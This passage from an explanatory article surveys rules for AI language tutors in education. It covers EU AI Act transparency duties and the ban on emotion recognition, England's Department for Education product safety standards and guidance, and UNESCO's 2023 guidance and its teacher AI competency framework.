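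Some other rules apply even to a tutor that isn't high-risk. Suppliers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer students' emotions from their faces or voices in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school's voice tutor may therefore correct a pupil's pronunciation but not judge from the pupil's voice whether they are embarrassed.

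### British standards and UNESCO guidance

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In England, the Department for Education published *Generative AI: product safety standards* in January 2025 and revised them in January 2026. The standards are meant mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. Under them, suppliers should filter harmful content, keep records of use, alert staff to safety concerns, protect pupils' data and test their products.

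The revision added standards on manipulation and on children's thinking skills, emotional development and mental health. It favours tools that lead pupils towards an answer, much as the mother in Corder's example did with the verb "saw", over tools that give them the answer. The standards are not themselves law, and they set no limit on how often a tutor may explain grammar wrongly.

The department's separate guidance on generative AI leaves that problem to schools. It says teachers should use their professional judgement to check AI output for accuracy and suitability, and that they and their school remain responsible for the material they produce with it. It also says pupils should use generative AI at school only with safeguards such as close supervision. For a language class, the guidance calls for a teacher more strongly than the EU's rules on practice chatbots do, but it doesn't specify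 how much of a conversation the teacher should read.

UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, cannot bind schools or companies. Its 2023 *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* recommends a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with AI chatbots. It lists one-to-one language practice as a possible use, so it doesn't reserve such practice for lessons with a teacher. It also calls for training teachers to use these tools responsibly. In 2024, UNESCO published a framework of 15 competencies for teachers, covering ethics, basic knowledge of AI and its use in teaching.
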